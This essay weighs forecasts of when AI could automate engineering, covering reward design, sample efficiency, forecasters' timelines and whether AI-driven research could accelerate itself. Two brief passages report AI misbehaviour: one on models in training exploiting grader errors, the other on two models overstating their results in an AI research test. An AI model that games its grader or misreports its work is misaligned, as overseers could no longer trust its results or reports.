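Reinforcement learning needs a score, and some engineering goals are hard to score. Suppose a programmer copies a discount rule into five places. The program passes every test, as it would if the rule appeared only once. A year later, someone changes four of the copies and misses the fifth. A reward based on the original tests would be the same whether the rule was written once or five times.

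*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) measures how coding agents degrade over a long series of changes. Developers could turn the same idea into a reward. After one model writes a program, a second model would try to make ten changes to it, and the first would get a higher reward if those changes were easy. Each attempt would take roughly eleven times as much compute. With a hundred times more compute, developers could use this reward for many tasks, but it would help only if the changes resembled those real users ask for.

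Developers can partly simulate the work of finding out what a customer wants. A second model plays a customer with a hidden list of requirements and reveals them only when asked, and a grader checks whether the finished design meets them. Real customers are harder to simulate because many don't know what they want until they see a first version.

Models can also grade work. *Continual Learning Exam* had a model mark submissions against 16,125 criteria written by people, and its judgments matched human ones 97% of the time. But an assignment averages about 27 criteria, and if errors were independent, the model would judge all 27 correctly only 42% of the time. A model in training could learn to exploit cases where its grader wrongly marks a criterion as met.

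The 97% figure also depended on people writing down the exact outcome and the evidence for each criterion. Without an answer key, the two AI panels in Luo and colleagues' study agreed only slightly more often than chance. Model graders therefore look most useful where an expert can state in advance what a good result is, and much less reliable where the skill in question is recognising a good result.

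Safety margins are particularly hard to learn. If a bracket has to carry 10 kilonewtons in a simulator and the reward favours low weight, a model will learn to design brackets that carry barely more than that. Developers can require twice the strength, as engineering standards often do for familiar structures. For a new material or an unusual use, someone has to decide how large the margin should be, based on what the simulator leaves out. Failures are too rare for a model to learn this by trial and error. If a design fails once in 10,000 years of use, watching a hundred copies for ten years would probably reveal no failures.

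Human engineers have the same difficulty. Few ever see their own bridge collapse, and they learn about margins from standards, textbooks, accident reports and senior colleagues. Much of that material is text a model can read in pretraining, so models can gain some judgment in these areas without a grader. But without one, developers can't use reinforcement learning to take that judgment far beyond what the model has learned from people, as they have done in mathematics.

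### Learning from few examples

People learn from far less data than models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Nesov's typical big model of 2026 would train on about 170 trillion tokens, roughly 600,000 times as much. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do.

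Reinforcement learning is especially inefficient on long tasks. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the most useful training tasks for a leading model are those it completes about half the time, and these can take more than a million output tokens to produce a single pass-or-fail result. Each operation in such training may therefore yield about a millionth as much information as in pretraining. Patel has suggested that this can be an advantage, because reinforcement learning changes only what affects the outcome and is less likely to overwrite other knowledge, but this doesn't reduce the compute that long attempts require.

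This inefficiency matters little when attempts are cheap and many people need the skill. If a model takes 10,000 attempts to learn a kind of software repair and each attempt costs $1, teaching the skill costs $10,000, or ten cents per engineer if 100,000 engineers use it. At that price, it doesn't matter that a person would have learned it from five examples. A trained model can also learn from a few examples within a session, even though its original training was very inefficient.

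More compute may not help current methods learn work where data or attempts are scarce. If a factory has had only six serious pump failures, more chips will not give an AI more real failures to learn from. Data is also scarce for physical tests and for projects that take years to show whether a decision was right. Running more copies of an AI at different companies would help with failures that many of the companies share, but Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand copies doing a job each learning a great deal and the next thousand much less.

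Compute can sometimes make up for missing data. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. For every step in the real game, it simulated dozens of games, which took much more computation but required little real experience. Patel suggests that language models could build simulations of a user's work and practise in them, which he calls dreaming. He considers this speculative, because simulating a workplace is much harder than simulating a board game. In engineering, this approach would work best where good simulators already exist.

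### Lambert on GPU engineering

Lambert's position falls between the forecast and Patel's objections. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at distributed GPU engineering, the work of making AI training and use run efficiently across many chips. Its results are easy to measure, for example as tokens per second per chip or cost per answer. He also thinks AI could automate much of pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of model designs and data for current kinds of models.

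But Lambert does not expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks researchers who expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs soon are responding to how quickly models have improved at engineering. Faster engineering makes experiments easier, but good ideas then become more valuable than good execution. He accepts that models may not develop economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

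GPU engineering is close to an ideal case for current methods. The measurements are exact, a model can repeat each experiment, and the companies that train the models profit directly from every improvement. Success there would be little evidence that a model could learn to choose a safety margin. But the forecast requires only competence in most engineering, not superhuman ability, so it could come true even if Lambert is right about the nature of the models. Cheap software engineering would also reduce the cost of building simulators and training environments for other fields. In the earlier example, that cost would have to fall almost 70-fold before it was worth training a model in a skill that only one engineer uses.

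## What do forecasters expect, and does AI research done by AI change the answer?

Forecasters' median dates range from November 2027 to 2050. Much of the difference comes from forecasting different levels of ability. The early dates are for AI that can replace programmers at a leading AI company, and the late ones are for AI that beats top professionals in every office job. All these dates could move earlier if AI improves its own training methods. AI already helps with code and experiments, but in tests it has been much weaker at inventing new methods.

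### The main forecasts

Nesov forecasts about a 10% chance per year from 2027 to 2032 of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any mental work), with a median of 2032 or 2033. These figures are consistent, because a 10% chance in every year that AI has not yet succeeded gives a total chance of 47% after six years and 52% after seven. The forecast assumes that the compute available to each leading company keeps growing two- to fourfold a year until about 2029. AI could automate most engineering without being this general, so that might happen earlier.

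In 2025, Epoch AI tried to predict the least that AI would be able to do by 2030. It extended the trends on existing benchmarks, assuming that the largest training runs would use a thousand times as much compute as those in 2025. It expected AI to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language. Epoch AI stressed that this method can't predict when general intelligence will arrive, because benchmarks may leave out the hardest work and some abilities had not yet begun to improve with scale. One of its examples was proving a substantial new theorem without help, which AI systems did in 2026, so the projection was too cautious about mathematics at least.

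The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In their model, an automated coder requires a certain amount of effective compute, so larger training runs and better methods both bring it closer. All three forecasters assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

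In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone: AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both medians assume the milestone arrives this century and would be later without that assumption.

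The last column of the table shows how much training compute would have grown between 2025 and each date if it grew 3.7-fold a year until 2028 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 | 14-fold |
| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | 70-fold |
| Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | 100-fold |
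| Nesov | General intelligence | 2032–2033 | 200- to 280-fold |
| Superforecasters | Better than top professionals in every office job | 2047 | 30,000-fold |
| Experts | Better than top professionals in every office job | 2050 | 85,000-fold |

If Kokotajlo is right, a hundredfold increase in training compute is far more than automating coding requires. The panel's dates are compatible with the claim about engineering only if engineering is much easier to automate than the hardest office jobs. The figures for 2047 and 2050 are only illustrative, since nobody knows whether chips can keep improving at this rate for that long.

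### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The panel's milestone comes much later than the automation of most engineering because it requires AI to beat top professionals in every occupation. If AI does so in 95 of 100 occupations by 2032 but takes until 2050 in the last one, the milestone arrives in 2050. The 90th percentile is also a high bar, because nine out of ten working engineers don't reach it.

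The automated coder is a narrower goal than automating engineering. AI could meet the definition while human engineers are still useful, because the definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. Suppose a team produces one unit of software a week without AI and 20 units with it, while AI alone produces five. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but keeping them adds 15 units a week. The AI also has to pass this test at only one company, whose engineers work on software that AI developers know unusually well.

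Definitions can't explain the whole gap. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That milestone is close to the one the panel considered, yet the dates are about two decades apart. The panel answered half a year earlier, which may explain part of the difference, but most of it must be real disagreement about the pace of progress.

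Forecasters who share a definition also disagree. Kokotajlo is 90% confident that an automated coder will exist by April 2030, while Lifland is 90% confident that one will exist by October 2070.

Individual forecasts move quickly too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he now thought an automated coder would need to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks. If the length of task AI can complete at that rate doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

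Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, who had doubted that models would soon learn on the job, now expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030. A single median date is not very reliable when forecasts shift this much within a year.

### Extrapolating from faster programming

Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast the automated coder from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the uplift is U, their simple version assumes that U − 1 doubles every T months:

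Months remaining = T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U* is the uplift at which an automated coder arrives. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a U* of 20. U − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. METR's second trial suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Starting from an uplift of 1.3 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder in Kokotajlo's forecast by only about nine months.

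The doubling time matters more. Kokotajlo based his estimate of it partly on the Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if the bias changed over that period. If uplift minus one (U − 1) doubled every 15 months instead of every five, the automated coder would arrive at the end of 2031. Slower growth in compute could cause such a delay, unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

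### Why 2027 to 2032 gets special weight

Nesov expects many advances to become possible only when companies have enough compute for them. Researchers find some almost immediately, while others take years because they need new ideas. The faster compute grows, the more advances become possible each year. Nesov therefore thinks the yearly chance of success is highest from 2027 to 2032, notably lower from 2032 to 2038 and lower still after that.

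To estimate how large the drop could be, suppose nobody knows how much compute success requires, and each further tenfold increase has the same chance of being enough. Compute grows tenfold in 1.8 years at 3.7-fold annual growth, but takes 6.8 years at 1.4-fold, so a 10% yearly chance would fall to about 2.6%. In practice the fall would be more gradual, because researchers would still be working out how to use the compute they already had. Nesov allows for this by expecting easy discoveries to continue until about 2032, even though growth slows from around 2029.

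Lifland's forecast has a similar shape, with about 15 percentage points of probability for each year from August 2026 to January 2030 and only about one point a year over the following four decades. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and in human labour to slow progress, before counting AI's own contribution to research.

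If AI has not automated most engineering by 2032, the chance of it doing so in any given year will probably have fallen by then, so success may be more than a year or two away. This argument is weaker if progress depends mainly on better methods, as it seems to have done at Anthropic in 2026. Even then, slower growth in compute would leave researchers with fewer extra chips for experiments.

### Doubts about scaling and about 2027

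A panel of experts assesses the field every five years for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). In its November 2026 report, the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but finds that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). The panel considers compute for frontier models too expensive and expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

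The panel thus doubts that much larger training runs are the way forward, but it does not predict that engineering will remain human work. It says AI is already transforming software development, among other fields, and expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Longer reasoning is also one of the current methods the claim relies on. The panel's most serious challenge to the claim is financial. It concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", and a hundredfold increase in compute by 2032 depends on budgets continuing to rise rapidly until at least late 2027.

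Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises another objection to the newest forecasts. METR's findings concern how quickly AI is taking over AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that this will happen, but think AI will then be short of data from other fields. Evidence from inside an AI company can't settle whether it will be. The objection applies more strongly to physical engineering than to software, where AI companies can generate much of the data themselves.

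### Tests of AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models can invent better training methods by comparing their results with those of a method people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

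Models do much better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

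If all of a company's research became 2.3 times as efficient, the gain would equal about two and a half years of hardware growth at the slow rate of 1.4-fold a year. But someone had already chosen the problems in *TasteVal*. The two tests suggest that current models search well for solutions to a given problem but are much worse at finding an idea that changes how training works. Each test covers few tasks, so this pattern could easily change with the next models.

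Kirgis et al. (July 2026) tested AI agents on something closer to a complete project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. For a forecast about engineering, the work the agents completed matters as much as their wrong conclusions.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached an early milestone, an automated research intern. By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

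The agents' abilities are uneven even in software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. Making models run efficiently is a large part of GPU engineering, a field that suits current methods unusually well. If agents still fail most of these inference tasks in a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

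### Has AI made research faster?

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

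Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may contribute a great deal while the overall pace stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But the October finding is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

Anthropic is the main counterexample, because METR attributed most of the company's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

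Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. Under the same model, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to research labour about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

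Multiplying the effects of experimental compute and AI assistance gives a pace about 1.4 times the old one. This is below METR's central estimate for Anthropic but within its range. The survey also leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already provided, and Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. AI has therefore probably sped up research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

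### Can the improvement sustain itself?

Better AI can do more research, which leads to still better AI. Working against this, the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more effort. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* weighs these two forces in an economic model. Davidson explains that the outcome in such models depends on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

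If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates once AI does the research. If r is below 1, the feedback weakens with each round. The economic analysis compared past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and found that r is probably above 1.

Davidson examined whether methods that work better in larger training runs have inflated this estimate. In a software explosion, AI would improve too quickly for compute to grow much, so new methods would get little of this extra benefit from scale.

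Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. In his example of a company whose measured yearly gain falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. A correction of that size changes whether r implies acceleration only if the original estimate is close to 1. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and no longer imply acceleration, but an estimate of 1.6 would fall to 1.2 and still imply it.

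In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra research labour clearly helps by itself. Compute could still cap the speed-up at several times the present pace.

Naam (2026) is more sceptical, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As an illustration, suppose each gain in capability leads to a further gain between a tenth and a fifth as large. An initial gain of 100 points would produce another 10 to 20, then 1 to 4, and the total would level off at 111 to 125. AI's contribution would be useful but would add no more than a quarter to progress from other sources.

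Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. He published this in September, before METR's findings. His later critique of AI forecasts also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has the fastest measured progress and which he criticises for releasing too little data. He still expects AI to improve very rapidly, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

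Training time is another limit. Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress can run away completely only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round doubled a model's capability but took three months, capability would grow 16-fold a year, which is very fast but never runs away. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert also regards self-improvement as real but does not expect it to cause a sudden takeoff.

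The claim about engineering doesn't require an explosion. If slower growth in compute would halve the pace of progress, AI that doubled the pace would offset the slowdown. The chance of success would then fall less after 2032 than Nesov expects, and more of the progress before 2032 would come from better methods.

### Would this confirm the claim or bypass it?

Suppose AI does most engineering by 2032 and earlier AI models did much of the research behind it. If those models built training environments, filtered data and tuned existing designs, the claim about current methods would be correct, because it allows gradual refinement, whether by people or machines. The claim would also hold if models ran RLVR on their successors, as Nesov described. But companies might then have used much of their extra compute for experiments, and the final training run might have needed far less than a hundredfold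 increase.

The result would be different if AI invented a new way of learning, such as a method that lets a model master a job from a few corrections, and automating engineering turned out to depend on it. The predicted date would be right, but the claim that current methods are enough would be wrong, because they would only have been enough to build the AI that invented the new method. Supporters could then defend only the weaker claim that people did not have to find the missing idea themselves. Nesov's original argument is close to this weaker claim, since it requires only an AI competent enough to build better successors.

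Outsiders may struggle to tell which of these happened, because AI companies publish little about their training. A company could find out by training a comparable model with all the refinements but without the new way of learning, then measuring how much engineering work that model could do.
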